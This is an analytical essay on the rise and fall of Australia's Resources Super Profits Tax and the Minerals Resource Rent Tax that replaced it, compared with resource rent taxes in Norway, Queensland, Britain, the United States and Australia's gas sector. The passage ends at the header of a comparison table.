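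The panel had expected these problems. It proposed rules like those of the petroleum tax, which Australia had applied since 1987, and gave the risk of inflated costs as one reason to keep the rate well below 100 per cent. Ergas and his colleagues reply that companies were still fighting in court over the petroleum tax's boundaries 24 years later. They prefer the incentives of a royalty, which leaves a company the whole benefit of any cost it saves, though they accept that a royalty reduces output. Which tax wastes more depends on the size of these effects, and they estimate neither. Their objection applies to any tax on profits, including ordinary company tax.

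Ergas and his colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the Brown tax cannot be a partnership because the state forces companies into it, and that miners would accept the terms voluntarily if they were attractive. The tax's defenders claimed only that worthwhile projects would still go ahead, not that miners would be as well off.

### The revenue forecast and the model

The Australian Treasury's *AFTS proposal* (2009) first costed the panel's version of the tax, assuming a July 2010 start. Officials expected the tax to raise A$4.0 billion in its first year and A$9.2 billion in its fourth, after crediting companies for state royalties. They rated the reliability of these figures "very low". They had made no explicit assumption about refunds for projects that closed, so the forecast did not separately estimate the cost of these refunds, which were central to the design. The minute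 also gives two different figures, 10 and 15 per cent, for the assumed increase in the value of existing mines' assets.

Part of any such revenue is payment for risk. In Frontier Economics' example of a project that costs 100 and returns 300 or nothing, with a bond rate of 5 per cent, the RSPT would collect 78 after a success and pay out 42 after a failure, an average gain of 18. Of that, 12 is the state's share of the rent and 6 compensates taxpayers for bearing 40 per cent of the project's risk. Ergas and his colleagues say that taxpayers cannot diversify this risk away, because mining profits rise and fall with the rest of the economy, and that governments that overlook it will promise too much spending. The Treasury called the extra volatility "a deliberate design feature" in a minute they quote. Any tax that shares losses has this volatility, which makes its revenue a poor basis for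 permanent commitments.

The government relied on a model by the consultancy KPMG Econtech to estimate the effect on the economy. Swan reported that replacing royalties with the RSPT would raise investment in resources by 4.5 per cent, employment by 7 per cent and output by 5.5 per cent. He also said the tax package would make the whole economy 0.7 per cent larger in the long run.

According to Frontier Economics, KPMG Econtech's model fixed the supply of mineral deposits and taxed only the return on them, so by assumption the tax could not discourage mining. The model also compared two hypothetical economies after all adjustment was complete, which left out deferred refunds, failed mines and the treatment of existing mines. KPMG Econtech declined to disclose the normal rates of return it had used to separate rent from the return on capital. Henry told a Senate committee that more realistic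 modelling was not feasible. Frontier Economics replied that the Treasury had used a suitable kind of model for its emissions trading plan, though the consultancy was also advertising its own services by offering to do the modelling.

KPMG Econtech's results support the case for replacing royalties with an ideal rent tax, which few economists disputed. They are not evidence that the RSPT was an ideal rent tax, because nobody had modelled the features that the miners and lenders objected to.

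The government kept some of those features open to negotiation. In the *Prime Minister Treasurer Minister for Resources, Energy and Tourism Joint Press Conference* on 1 June, Rudd (2010) insisted on the 40 per cent rate but offered to consult on detail, implementation and transition. When a journalist asked whether the uplift and the carrying forward of losses were negotiable, he only repeated that offer.

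## The mining industry's campaign and the tax that replaced it

Miners had already spent weeks campaigning against the whole RSPT when Rudd offered on 1 June 2010 to consult them about its details. His party replaced him as prime minister on 24 June, 53 days after he announced the tax. The following week his successor, Julia Gillard, agreed a narrower tax with the three largest mining companies. This Minerals Resource Rent Tax (MRRT) raised A$340 million in its first two years, compared with the A$12 billion the government had expected from the RSPT over the same period.

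### The 53 days

Swan presented the tax on 2 May, saying that Australians deserved a fair share of resources that belonged to all of them. According to the National Museum of Australia, Opposition Leader Tony Abbott called it a "big new tax" that would threaten the country's prosperity.

The government expected small mining companies to support the tax. They spend heavily on exploration and often find nothing, so they stood to gain from a state that shared their losses. But industry leaders united against the tax within days, according to *The power of hope* (2016), a study based on interviews with 18 people in the industry. The Minerals Council of Australia, the main industry body, paid for most of the television advertising. *How Mitch Hooke Axed the Mining Tax and Climate Action* (Rudd, 2020) reports that the advertisements ran about 33 times a day on free-to-air channels at the campaign's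 peak. Hooke was the Council's chief executive.

Companies also threatened to hold back investment. Fortescue put projects worth A$15 billion to A$20 billion on hold. A takeover of the miner Macarthur Coal collapsed in May, and the tax was blamed. Most of the large miners said they were reviewing their Australian operations.

The government wanted to respond with its own advertisements, but its rules required an independent committee to vet them and barred them from attacking the government's opponents or serving a party's interests. On 10 May Swan asked the Cabinet Secretary, Joe Ludwig, for an exemption. Ludwig granted it in the last week of May because of "extreme urgency" or other compelling reasons (Maher 2010, *Swan granted special waiver to plan advertising blitz against miners*, *The Australian*). One of the grounds was that misinformation about the tax was affecting financial markets.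 Abbott pointed out that Rudd had denied that morning that the tax had affected markets, and that in opposition Rudd had called government advertising "a cancer on our democracy".

When Gillard became prime minister, she withdrew the government's advertisements and asked the miners to withdraw theirs. The Independent's *Mining industry claims triumph over Henry tax as Rudd goes* reports that Rio Tinto agreed on condition that talks cover its demands that the new tax not apply retrospectively and that the rate keep Australia competitive. Swan, who had designed the RSPT, and the resources minister, Martin Ferguson, then negotiated with BHP Billiton, Rio Tinto and Xstrata. The two sides signed an agreement on 1 July.

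### What the campaign cost

Estimates of the industry's spending run from A$7 million to A$100 million because they measure different things. The A$7 million was a marketing journalist's guess, which Michael West Media's *Resource tax deal shows power of advertising and public relations* (2010) repeated on the day Gillard announced the deal. The A$100 million was what the industry reportedly had available. Rudd puts that sum at A$90 million.

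The Australian Electoral Commission published the actual spending in February 2011. The Minerals Council had spent A$17.2 million, BHP Billiton A$4.2 million, Rio Tinto A$537,000 and the Association of Mining and Exploration Companies, which represents smaller firms, A$274,000. The London Mining Network, which campaigns against mining companies, described the figures as the price of bringing down a prime minister. The four amounts total A$22.2 million over six weeks. Rudd adds A$1.9 million in donations to the Liberal and National parties, which opposed the tax.

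The miners started their campaign earlier than the government, whose advertisements ran for less than a month before Gillard withdrew them. The government had budgeted A$38 million for its campaign, so the miners did not win by having more money.

### Jobs and savings against a fair share

Newspapers gave the miners' case far more coverage than the government's. For *Media framing of the Resources Super Profits Tax*, Gilding, Merlot and colleagues searched nine Australian newspapers from 23 April to 24 June 2010 and found 331 stories that contained an argument for or against the tax. Of the 753 arguments they counted, 530 were against it. The table sorts the arguments by subject.

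| Subject of the argument | For the tax | Against the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the mining industry | 39 | 241 |
| How the government made and defended its decision | 82 | 116 |
| Effect on the Australian economy | 30 | 128 |
| Fairness | 72 | 45 |
| Total | 223 | 530 |

The three most common arguments against the tax were that it would reduce investment in mining, create "sovereign risk" and stop mines from expanding. Sovereign risk usually means the danger that a state will default on its debts or seize property. Supporters of the tax argued more often that the miners were exaggerating (52 times) than that the tax would make Australia more equal (46 times). The miners' response on fairness, that they already paid enough tax, appeared 40 times.

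The government had few allies in print. Parties of the left and government agencies made 154 of the 223 arguments in favour of the tax, while trade unions and community groups together made only 20. Small and medium-sized miners made 157 arguments against it, more than the big companies did.

Gilding and colleagues conclude that newspapers adopted the industry's framing of the issue and treated its interests as the nation's. Their count of arguments supports the first claim better than the second. Dozens of mining companies had a direct stake in the tax and hardly any organisation had an equal stake in defending it, so even a newspaper that reported everyone would have printed more objections than endorsements. The count also does not show what readers came to believe. The *Australian Financial Review*, whose readers had the closest interest in business, was the most balanced of the nine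 newspapers, with 43 per cent of its arguments in favour of the tax. Murray and Nyberg (2020), in *Industry vs. government*, also found that the industry fitted its message to the media's coverage, turning separate complaints into one consistent case against the tax.

The miners' least defensible claim was that the tax would be a "hand grenade" for retirement savings. Retirement funds own mining shares, so they would have borne part of any loss on existing mines. But the government meant to use the tax to support higher retirement contributions from employers, and the Australian Institute of Superannuation Trustees, which represents the funds' trustees, complained to regulators about the campaign. Garnaut later told a Senate inquiry that a lawful tax change should not be called sovereign risk, and that the term's use in this debate was "just the cut and thrust of politics and lobbying". Owners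 had a real grievance about the treatment of existing mines. The warning about investment is harder to judge because the RSPT never took effect.

### The July deal

The agreement changed nearly every feature of the tax.

| | RSPT | MRRT |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 40% | 22.5% |
| Minerals | All, apart from petroleum already under its own rent tax | Iron ore and coal |
| Uplift on losses | Government bond rate | Bond rate plus 7 percentage points |
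| Losses still unused when a mine closes | State refunds 40% | No general refund |
| Deduction for existing mines | Book value, over five years | Book value, or market value over the life of the assets |
| State royalties credited | Those already introduced or announced | All, including later increases |
| Small miners | No exemption | No tax on yearly profits up to A$75 million |

The headline rate of the MRRT was 30 per cent, but companies could exclude a quarter of their profit as a reward for their specialist skills. This addressed Freebairn's objection that some apparent rent on ore is a return on know-how. Onshore oil and gas moved to the existing petroleum tax. The MRRT's threshold was A$50 million until Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament whose vote the government needed, negotiated a higher one.

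The deal replaced a tax modelled on Brown's with the older kind of resource rent tax, in which a high uplift on carried-forward losses has to make up for the lack of a refund. That suited companies with profitable mines, which were sure to use their deductions. Over ten years, a loss of 100 would grow to 179 at a bond rate of 6 per cent, but to 339 at the new tax's uplift of 13 per cent. An explorer whose only project failed would be worse off, because it would get no refund. Henry confirmed to a Senate committee that the MRRT would be worse for jobs and investment than the RSPT.

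To see how the changes worked together, suppose an iron ore mine has 25 years left, earns 40 a year at the mine gate and pays 7 of that to the state in royalties. Investors who require a 10 per cent return would value the remaining 33 a year at about 300, but the mine's book value is only 100. The example ignores company tax and new spending.

Under the RSPT, the owner would have finished deducting the book value after five years. The tax would then have been 40 per cent of 40, or 16 a year, and the government would have kept 9 after refunding the 7 in royalties. At a rate of 22.5 per cent, the tax falls to 9 and the government keeps 2. Cutting the rate by less than half therefore cuts the government's net revenue by more than three quarters, because the royalty credit stays at 7.

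The market-value option eliminates the remaining tax. The owner can deduct 300 over 25 years, or 12 a year. The tax on the 28 left after this deduction is 6.3, at 22.5 per cent, and the royalty credit of 7 cancels it. The unused 0.7 of credit grows at the bond rate plus 7 points until the owner can use it.

Market value has this effect because the price of a mine includes the rent that buyers expect from it. If the owner can deduct that price, the tax falls mainly on profits beyond those expected in May 2010. Jonathan Pincus, who with Ergas had criticised the RSPT, made this point to a Senate inquiry in 2013. Garnaut told the same inquiry that such a deduction gave away the revenue from established projects "almost by definition". He exaggerated slightly, because the yearly instalments earned no interest and so did not fully shield the expected rent. Another economist told the inquiry that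 the deduction would erode revenue heavily for at least five years but not for ever.

The concession was defensible because it answered Ergas's objection that book values would have made ordinary returns on old mines look like super profits. But the government had been counting on existing mines for its early revenue, and by protecting their owners it gave up most of the money it had planned to spend.

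The changes to minerals and thresholds probably mattered less. *Bills Digest no. 27 2013–14*, a Parliamentary Library briefing (Dale, Swoboda and colleagues, 2013), reports that iron ore and coal earned about 45 per cent of the mining sector's profits. But Henry expected most of the revenue to come from iron ore, so the other minerals would have raised less than their share of profits suggests. The threshold spared only companies that would have paid little tax.

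### Forecasts and receipts

The government said at first that the deal would cost only A$1.5 billion over the first two years, reducing revenue from A$12 billion to A$10.5 billion. But A$6 billion of the new figure came from higher forecasts of commodity prices. On the old assumptions the deal cost A$7.5 billion, as Swan conceded in his economic statement two weeks later. The Opposition-led Senate inquiry that had pressed for this figure also reported the government's admission that the RSPT would have raised twice as much as the May budget had forecast. The deal therefore cut expected revenue from A$12 billion to A$4.5 billion on the old assumptions, or from about A$24 billion to A$10.5 billion on the new ones.

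The forecasts then fell almost every time the government revised them.

| Date of forecast | 2012–13 (A$ billion) | 2013–14 (A$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 (RSPT) | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| July 2010 (MRRT) | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| November 2010 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| May 2012 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| October 2012 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| May 2013 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| May 2014 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

These figures come from the Australian Treasury's *Repeal of the Minerals Resource Rent Tax* (2014), a statement by ministers who wanted to abolish the tax, but the figures match those in the earlier budgets. The first two quarterly payments raised A$126 million, or A$88 million after allowing for lower company tax receipts.

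Swan blamed falling commodity prices and the strong Australian dollar, and the large miners agreed. Western Australia's treasury disagreed. Between the 2012 budget and the mid-year update, the federal forecast of revenue from the tax fell by 33 per cent, while the state's forecast of iron ore royalties fell by only 11 per cent, although both depended on the same prices. This is weaker evidence than the state thought, because a tax on profit is meant to fall faster than a royalty when prices drop. If ore sells for 100 and costs 60 to produce, an 11 per cent fall in price cuts royalties by 11 per cent but profit by more than a quarter.

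The later fall, from A$2 billion to A$0.2 billion, is much harder to blame on prices. Parliament of Australia's *Explaining the revenue shortfall* reports that Martin Parkinson, Henry's successor at the Treasury, said the A$2 billion forecast already allowed for changes in prices, exchange rates and royalties. His officials could not tell which starting base each company would choose or what value it would put on ore at the mine gate. Valuing ore at that point had already been a difficulty under the RSPT.

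The companies' accounts point to the starting base. Rio Tinto, BHP Billiton and Xstrata told the Senate inquiry that they held potential tax deductions worth roughly A$12 billion, A$10 billion and A$11 billion, which they had not recorded as assets because they did not expect to earn enough to use them. Together these exceeded the A$22.5 billion the government first expected the MRRT to raise in four years. Dale and colleagues caution that such figures do not measure exactly how much tax the companies would avoid. Still, with deductions that large, the companies were unlikely to pay much MRRT soon, even if prices recovered.

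The tax raised little revenue, but small miners still had to do the paperwork. Their association estimated that they had spent more than A$20 million on it in the first year, mostly to show that they owed nothing. They could file a simpler return, but only by giving up deductions that might save them tax later.

### Repeal

Parliament passed the MRRT in March 2012, and it took effect on 1 July. In August 2013 the High Court unanimously rejected Fortescue's argument that the tax was unconstitutional. Abbott's coalition, which had promised at two elections to abolish the tax, won power that September.

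Repealing the tax cost the new government little, and the chance to cut the spending linked to it made repeal attractive. Labor had promised to use the money for higher retirement savings, tax breaks for small businesses and payments to people on low incomes, and had kept most of these promises when the revenue failed to arrive. Dale and colleagues estimate that repeal lost A$3.3 billion in revenue over four years. The same bill cancelled or delayed linked measures worth A$13.9 billion, so it improved the budget by A$10.6 billion. No law tied the spending to the tax, but Labor had linked them to make the tax popular, and its opponents used that link to justify cutting both.

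The Senate at first refused to pass the repeal. By July 2014 fewer than 20 companies had paid anything, and more than 125 others had filed returns without paying. Running the tax had cost the tax office over A$50 million. In the June quarter the tax raised only A$600,000, according to Mining Weekly's *MRRT raised ‘next to no revenue’ over the past 3 months*. In September the government won the remaining votes from the party of Clive Palmer, a mining businessman, after agreeing to keep some of the payments for two or three more years. The tax ended on 30 September 2014.

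Labor senators argued that the MRRT was a long-term tax and that revenue would come once companies had finished investing and used up their deductions. They had a point, since the tax lasted little more than two years and Australia's petroleum rent tax had raised A$28 billion over 25 years. But the MRRT's deductions were so large that even patient supporters could not say when that revenue would come.

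### Why the RSPT fell

Political scientists have argued over the case because it seems to test how much power business has over an elected government. Stephen Bell and Andrew Hindmoor explained it by combining the structural power of business, which comes from governments' need for companies to invest, with the power of ideas, here meaning what ministers and voters believed the tax would do. In their reply, *The Political Power of Big Business*, Marsh and Chris Lewis (2014) largely accept this account of events. But they argue that Bell and Hindmoor explained only part of the case because they made only partial use of the work of Charles Lindblom, whose *Politics and Markets* is a classic on business power. Bell and Hindmoor (2014) defended both their theory and their reading of the evidence in *The Politics of Australia's Mining Tax*.

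The companies' threat to withhold investment was weaker than it sounded, because they could delay new mines but could not move the ore. In the week Rudd lost office, BHP Billiton and Rio Tinto agreed to pay higher royalties in Western Australia to proceed with a US$116 billion iron ore venture. Mining investment then grew from A$47 billion in 2010–11 to a planned A$119 billion in 2012–13. *Dissenting Report by Senator Bishop*, a Labor defence of the MRRT, takes this growth as proof that the tax did no harm. A Western Australian official told Bishop that a tax raising almost nothing could hardly have deterred anyone. The growth shows only that the campaign did no lasting damage to Australia's reputation with investors.

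Fortescue was a partial exception. Because of its heavy debts, its delays may have been genuine while those of the richer companies were mostly a bargaining position.

Advertising explains more, though it probably didn't change what Australians thought of mining companies. The Independent reported when Rudd lost office that a higher levy was still popular with much of the public, and in January 2014 a UMR Research poll found that most Australians thought multinational miners paid too little tax. But the advertisements could make this particular tax risky for Labor just before an election. Michael West Media's column argued that Gillard settled quickly because she feared more of them during the campaign. If so, the money the miners had yet to spend mattered more than the A$22 million they had spent. Deakin University's *Changing attitudes to the carbon tax* reports that Hooke later told the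 Minerals Council's members that the "new paradigm is one of public contest through the popular media" and asked them for money to fight that tax too. Barely a week after the deal, the head of Rio Tinto used Rudd's fate to warn other governments against raising mining taxes.

The design of the tax and the lack of consultation helped the miners mainly by keeping them united. The Senate Economics References Committee, which had an Opposition majority, said the government had published a finished proposal without first consulting the companies or the states, despite an earlier promise to do so. Small explorers were the allies the government most needed. *The power of hope* attributes their opposition to optimism. It argues that mining entrepreneurs and their investors hope for extraordinary returns against the odds, and were unmoved by a scheme that shared losses in exchange for part of those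 returns.

Financial calculation could also explain the opposition to the RSPT. Suppose the explorer in Boadway and Keen's example, who spends 10 million on a one-in-ten chance of 160 million, worked in Australia. Under a Brown tax at 40 per cent, the state would pay A$4 million at the start. Under the RSPT, the explorer would still have to raise the full A$10 million, would keep about A$100 million if it succeeded, and would have to wait for its refund if it failed. Its shareholders could reasonably oppose the tax because they would put up the same money for a smaller prize. It is difficult to tell from the interviews whether hope or this kind of calculation led to the opposition. A cash payment at the start would have tested the financial explanation, and might have split the industry.

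Consultation after the change of prime minister split the industry. The three companies in the negotiations got the market-value starting base, which was worth most to owners of large, established mines. BHP Billiton and Rio Tinto did not publicly oppose the MRRT, while Fortescue and the smaller miners' association fought it. If the government had negotiated with a wider group at the start, it would probably have met less opposition, but it would have had to make concessions in return.

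The last explanation is that Rudd was already weak. The Independent attributed his removal to his broken promise to introduce carbon trading, not to the tax. Gilding and colleagues also do not attribute his fall to the tax alone, but they think hostile coverage of the tax affected when he fell. His weakness helps explain why Labor changed leaders in June, but not why Gillard, with a new leader's advantages, gave up more than half of the expected revenue within eight days.

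Rudd blames his colleagues as well as the miners. He says that Andrew Forrest, Fortescue's chief executive, had agreed to stand beside him and endorse the tax, and that Gillard and Swan moved against him the next day. If that is right, the industry's united opposition was about to break. But Rudd wrote this ten years later, has an obvious interest in the story, and does not say what he had offered Forrest in return. Newspapers had quoted Forrest against the tax more often than anyone else in the industry. His support also would not have bound BHP Billiton, Rio Tinto and Xstrata, which could have kept advertising until the election.

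## How other rent taxes have fared against industry opposition

The campaign against the RSPT is the most famous contest over a rent tax, but one defeat is weak evidence of how such contests usually end. Since 2022, Norway, Queensland and Britain have all imposed new taxes on natural resources over industry objections, and all remain in force. A US oil tax introduced in 1980 lasted eight years, and Australians have been debating a tax on gas exports in 2026.

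### Norway's salmon tax

Norwegian salmon farmers need a state licence to raise fish in pens in the fjords. Licences last indefinitely and the state limits their number, so new competitors cannot take away the holders' rent. The Norwegian Government's *Resource rent tax on aquaculture* estimated this rent at NOK 11.8 billion for 2021. On 28 September 2022, the government proposed taxing it at 40 per cent from January 2023.

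Sjømat Norge's *Lakseskatten* (2024), a report by the industry association, says that more than NOK 50 billion of share value disappeared from the Oslo stock exchange after the announcement. A tax on rent should cause a fall of roughly that size. Forty per cent of NOK 11.8 billion is NOK 4.7 billion a year, and losing that sum every year would cost investors who require a return of around 9 per cent about NOK 50 billion. The fall shows that shareholders expected to lose part of the profit on existing farms, not that new farms had stopped being worthwhile. But companies also put investments on hold, worth tens of billions of kroner according to opposition members of parliament, and industry workers protested outside the Storting.

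The Norwegian government received about 420 responses to its consultation. In its March 2023 bill, it lowered the rate to 35 per cent, exempted the first NOK 70 million of profit and promised half the revenue to local government (Norwegian Government, 2023). It kept the basic design, a cash flow tax with immediate deductions for investment at sea. Companies carry losses forward with interest, and when a company closes, the state pays out the tax value of its remaining losses, as the RSPT would have required.

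It also conceded little to existing farms. Owners could deduct the remaining tax value of their old investments, but for licences they could deduct only 40 per cent of what they had paid the state for recent ones. A full deduction for licences would have given away the revenue, as the market-value option did in Australia's MRRT.

The minority government still needed votes. Two parties on its left wanted a higher rate, but in May 2023 it made a deal with the Liberals and the small party Patient Focus instead. The deal cut the rate to 25 per cent and lowered the value assigned to licences for the wealth tax. The salmon farmer Grieg Seafood called the result "significantly better" than the original proposal, according to The Fish Site. A rent tax on onshore wind farms, which the government had sent out for consultation alongside the salmon tax, also ended up at 25 per cent. SANDS's *Skattesatser,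 fradrag og beløpsgrenser i 2025 og regjeringens forslag for 2026*, a law firm's list of tax rates, shows no change to either rate in the 2026 budget proposal.

The salmon tax has raised much less than the government hoped. The government had expected about NOK 4 billion a year, according to *Lakseoppdretterne må betale for seg!* (Skonhoft, 2026), an article by an economist who wants the farmers to pay more. The tax raised NOK 868 million for 2023, after a separate fee on each kilogram of fish was deducted, according to the finance minister's answer in Stortinget's *Spørsmål til skriftlig besvarelse nr. 2068* (2025). Skonhoft says it raised even less for 2024.

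The answer also lists the total tax of each of the 107 companies liable. Subtracting company tax, at 22 per cent of income, suggests that three of them (Nordsjø Fjordbruk, Nordlaks Havbruk and Nova Sea Havbruk) owed almost half of the rent tax. The sea-farming companies of Mowi, SalMar, Lerøy and Grieg Seafood are listed as owing no tax of either kind. The list does not include reasons, and companies can still correct their returns. Investment deductions may be part of the explanation, as may the price of the fish, which the companies set for themselves that year.

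Norway's rent tax on salmon farming covers only the profit made in the sea, but farmers seldom sell fish straight from the pen. Suppose a group spends 60 raising fish that are worth 100 there. The rent tax is 25 per cent of the 40 profit, or 10. If the farming company instead sells the fish for 80 to a sister company that slaughters and packs them, the rent tax falls to 5. The other 20 of profit moves to the sister company, which pays only ordinary company tax on it. Norway had the same problem with oil in the 1970s and responded by setting official prices. Since July 2024, an independent council has been able to set them for salmon.

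The industry and its allies have focused their opposition on this council. The Conservatives, the Progress Party, the Liberals and the Christian Democrats argued in Stortinget's *Innst. 179 S (2024–2025)* (2025) that no council could price fish correctly when quality and costs vary so much, and that companies should pay tax on their invoiced prices. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, replied that oil companies had also disliked official prices at first and now rarely complained. In March 2025, a committee majority rejected abolishing the council.

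Before that year's election, salmon companies gave NOK 18 million to parties critical of the tax (Kristiansen and Yttredal, 2026, *Lakselobbyen ga 18 millioner kroner i valgkampstøtte*). The new Storting has asked the government to abolish the council from 2027. The government responded in October by proposing NOK 20.1 million to keep it running (Omre, 2026, *Stortinget ba om avvikling*). The Conservatives have also proposed cutting the rate to 15 per cent, though farmers would have less need of a lower rate if they could choose the price used to calculate their tax.

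In public the industry argues more broadly that it already pays a lot of tax. Langeland (2026), writing for Sjømat Norge in *Fra fordommer til fakta om lakseskatten*, says that salmon farming's share of tax is three times its share of the economy. Australian miners have made a similar argument since their victory over Rudd. B&T's *Mining Companies Bankroll New Ad Campaign Linking Taxes To Public Services* describes advertisements about the A$63 billion that the miners paid in taxes and royalties in 2022. These figures do not show how much of the rent the public receives, because an industry with very high profits would pay more than its share of tax even if nobody taxed its rent.

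### Queensland's coal royalties

In 2022, with coal prices very high, Queensland's Labor government took the cruder approach of adding three bands to the state's coal royalty. Companies now pay 20 per cent on the part of the price above A$175 a tonne, 30 per cent above A$225 and 40 per cent above A$300, according to Mining Connection.

At a price of A$350 a tonne, the new bands take A$10, A$22.50 and A$20, or A$52.50 in total. A mine with costs of A$120 a tonne, including its normal return, earns a rent of A$230 and pays 23 per cent of it under these bands. A mine with costs of A$290 earns a rent of A$60 and pays 88 per cent. Both mines also pay the older bands on the first A$175. A rent tax, which the Henry review had wanted, would take much less per tonne from the second mine than from the first.

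The royalty has nevertheless survived. The Liberal National Party won the 2024 state election after promising to leave the rates alone, and Premier David Crisafulli has since repeated the promise. His first budget kept the rates until 2028–29. The Queensland Resources Council, which represents the companies, called this "a continuation of a bad policy", according to Mining Weekly's *Queensland budget misses mark on resource sector reform*, and said investor confidence was at an all-time low.

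Coal royalties brought in more than A$10 billion in their best year, including revenue from the older bands. Revenue then fell with the coal price. Royalties on all resources dropped from A$12.8 billion to A$7.9 billion in a year. Australian Mining's *Queensland budget backs critical minerals as coal delivers billions* reports a forecast of A$6.9 billion from coal for 2026–27.

Several differences help explain why Queensland succeeded where Rudd failed, though nobody can test them separately. Queensland already charged a royalty, so it didn't need a new tax or a credit for another government's charges. It raised the rates on one mineral, while the RSPT gave nearly every miner in the country a reason to join the campaign against it. Queensland was also collecting the money in the year it announced the change. The RSPT would not have started for more than two years, which gave the miners a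 whole election campaign to fight a tax that had not yet funded anything.

By the time Crisafulli took office, cutting the royalty would have taken billions of dollars out of his budget. Voters had also benefited from the money. *Coal Royalties and Queensland's Budget*, an unsigned commentary on queensland.pages.dev, says the royalties helped pay for a A$1,000 rebate on every household's electricity bill.

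### Britain's moving target

Britain's Energy Profits Levy is an extra tax on profits from North Sea oil and gas production. A Conservative government introduced it in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices, and described it as temporary. Conservative and Labour governments have since raised and extended it.

| Announced | Levy | Total tax on profits | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
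| 2022, at launch | 25% | 65% | December 2025 |
| November 2022 | 35% | 75% | March 2028 |
| March 2024 | 35% | 75% | March 2029 |
| Autumn 2024 | 38% | 78% | March 2030 |

Tax Journal's *Spring budget 2024 extension of energy profits levy* (2024) notes that the March 2024 extension came only four months after ministers had reaffirmed the 2028 date. The total rate now matches Norway's, which has not changed since 1992. But for a company that approved a North Sea project in 2022, the levy's end date has since been pushed back by more than four years.

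Governments also changed the allowances. A company that spent 100 on cutting emissions from its production could at first deduct an extra 80, and the full deduction of 180 saved it 63 in tax at a levy of 35 per cent. When the levy rose to 38 per cent in November 2024, the government cut the extra deduction to 66 per cent, according to the regulator, NSTA, which kept the tax saving at about 63. The government also abolished the extra deduction for other investment.

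The industry did win a price floor. The levy will end early if the average prices of both oil and gas stay at or below set thresholds for six months, and the first oil threshold was $71.40 a barrel. The industry's trade body, Offshore Energies UK, argued that replacing the levy in 2026 would raise tax receipts by £15.7 billion because companies would invest and produce more, according to Energy Connects' *UK Keeps Oil and Gas Windfall Tax in 'Bitter Blow' to Sector*. That estimate comes from an interested party. Ministers kept the levy in the November 2025 budget. They then spent months discussing an early end with the companies, but shelved the idea when the conflict in Iran began (OGV Energy, 2026).

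Receipts from the UK's Energy Profits Levy have been modest. *HMT*, a Treasury announcement reposted by Veolia, forecasts almost £26 billion by March 2028. *Energy Profits Levy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Cliffipedia, puts actual receipts at £2.6 billion in 2022–23 and £3.6 billion in 2023–24. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, has promised to repeal the levy, which her own party created.

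A permanent tax is due to replace the levy in 2030, or sooner if prices fall below the floor. Under draft legislation published in July (UK Government, 2026), companies will pay 35 per cent of their revenue above a threshold price, whatever their costs. Deloitte's *Upstream oil and gas taxation* gives the thresholds for 2026–27 as $90 a barrel for oil and 90p a therm for gas. Companies will know the rule in advance, as they never did with the levy, but Britain will be taxing revenue from high prices instead of profits.

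### The American windfall tax of 1980

The United States has tried such a tax. In 1979 the government still controlled the price of most domestic oil, and President Carter wanted to let it rise to the world level. Congress feared that oil companies would make large profits they had done nothing to earn. The two sides compromised on the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax, which Carter signed in April 1980.

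The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* describes the tax as an excise on the difference between the market price of a barrel and a base price that rose with inflation. Large companies paid 70 per cent of the difference on oil from old fields and smaller producers paid 50 per cent, with lower rates for oil that was newly discovered or costly to extract. Despite its name, the tax depended on profit only through a cap of 90 per cent of the net income from a barrel.

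In 1980 the average base price for old oil was $12.81 and the world price was $32.37. A large company therefore paid 70 per cent of the $19.56 difference, or $13.69 a barrel. It could deduct this from its income, which at a company tax rate of 46 per cent reduced the after-tax cost to $7.39. By 1988 inflation had raised the base price to $19.54, while oil sold for about $13.25, so no tax was due.

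Congress expected the 1980 US windfall profit tax on crude oil to raise $393 billion in gross revenue over eleven years, but it raised $80 billion. The net gain was about $38 billion after lost income tax and other offsets. The forecasts had assumed that oil prices would keep rising. Officials had expected $52.5 billion for 1987, but the tax raised $15 million that year.

Producers also won concessions. Nearly every tax law of the 1980s amended the windfall tax. The most important amendment, in 1981, cut the rates on new oil, exempted small wells owned by independent producers and gave a credit to landowners who received royalties. By 1985 a third of domestic oil was exempt. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the tax reduced American production by 1.2 to 8.0 per cent. The range is wide because nobody knows how strongly producers responded to the price they received.

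President Reagan had campaigned for repeal in 1980, and members of Congress proposed it repeatedly, but they did not succeed while the tax was raising substantial revenue, including almost $55 billion between 1981 and 1983. Congress abolished it in August 1988, when it raised almost no revenue but still created a good deal of paperwork for the companies and the tax office. It was already due to expire in 1993.

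### Australia's argument over gas

Australia's petroleum resource rent tax, in force since 1987, applies to gas and takes 40 per cent of a project's profit after the project has recovered its costs plus an annual uplift. In the form Hogan described in 2012, the uplift on most spending was the bond rate plus 5 percentage points. If the bond rate is 6 per cent, an unused loss of 100 grows to 284 in ten years, so an expensive export plant can operate for a long time before its owners owe any of this tax.

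Critics say companies have escaped Australia's petroleum resource rent tax. The independent senator David Pocock writes in *Additional Comments from Senator David Pocock* that the tax was meant to return about 8 per cent of export revenue and has returned less than 2 per cent for most of the past decade. Low revenue alone does not prove that companies have escaped the tax, since a project that has only just recovered its costs has earned little rent. Pocock and the Australia Institute, a left-leaning think tank, want a 25 per cent tax on the value of gas exports, which the institute says would raise A$17 billion a year. Ken Henry, who led the 2010 tax review, has also complained that the public is losing out.

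Their proposal is closer to a royalty than to the rent tax Henry's review recommended, because it would apply regardless of costs. Business groups say heavier taxes would stop new projects. The conflict in the Middle East gave both sides new arguments by raising the exporters' profits and making their customers more anxious about supply.

In March 2026 the Senate voted down the Greens' amendment calling for a 25% gas export tax by 43 votes to 8, according to Accounting Times' *Senate votes down Greens' proposal for 25% gas export tax* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Australia to Consider Natural Gas Export Tax as Profits Spike* (2026) reported that government senators backed an inquiry on 30 March and that the Treasury was modelling a windfall levy on gas and coal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then ruled out the export tax before the May budget. The inquiry reported on 7 May without a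 majority view on the tax because a recommendation needed Labor or Liberal support, according to The Greens' *Inquiry calls for gas tax review after Middle East conflict* (2026). Pocock says the campaign will continue.

### Seven contests compared

The table adds Norway's petroleum tax and the Australian mining tax to these cases and leaves out the wind tax, which followed the salmon tax closely.

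| Tax | Rate | What the industry won | Revenue | In force in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
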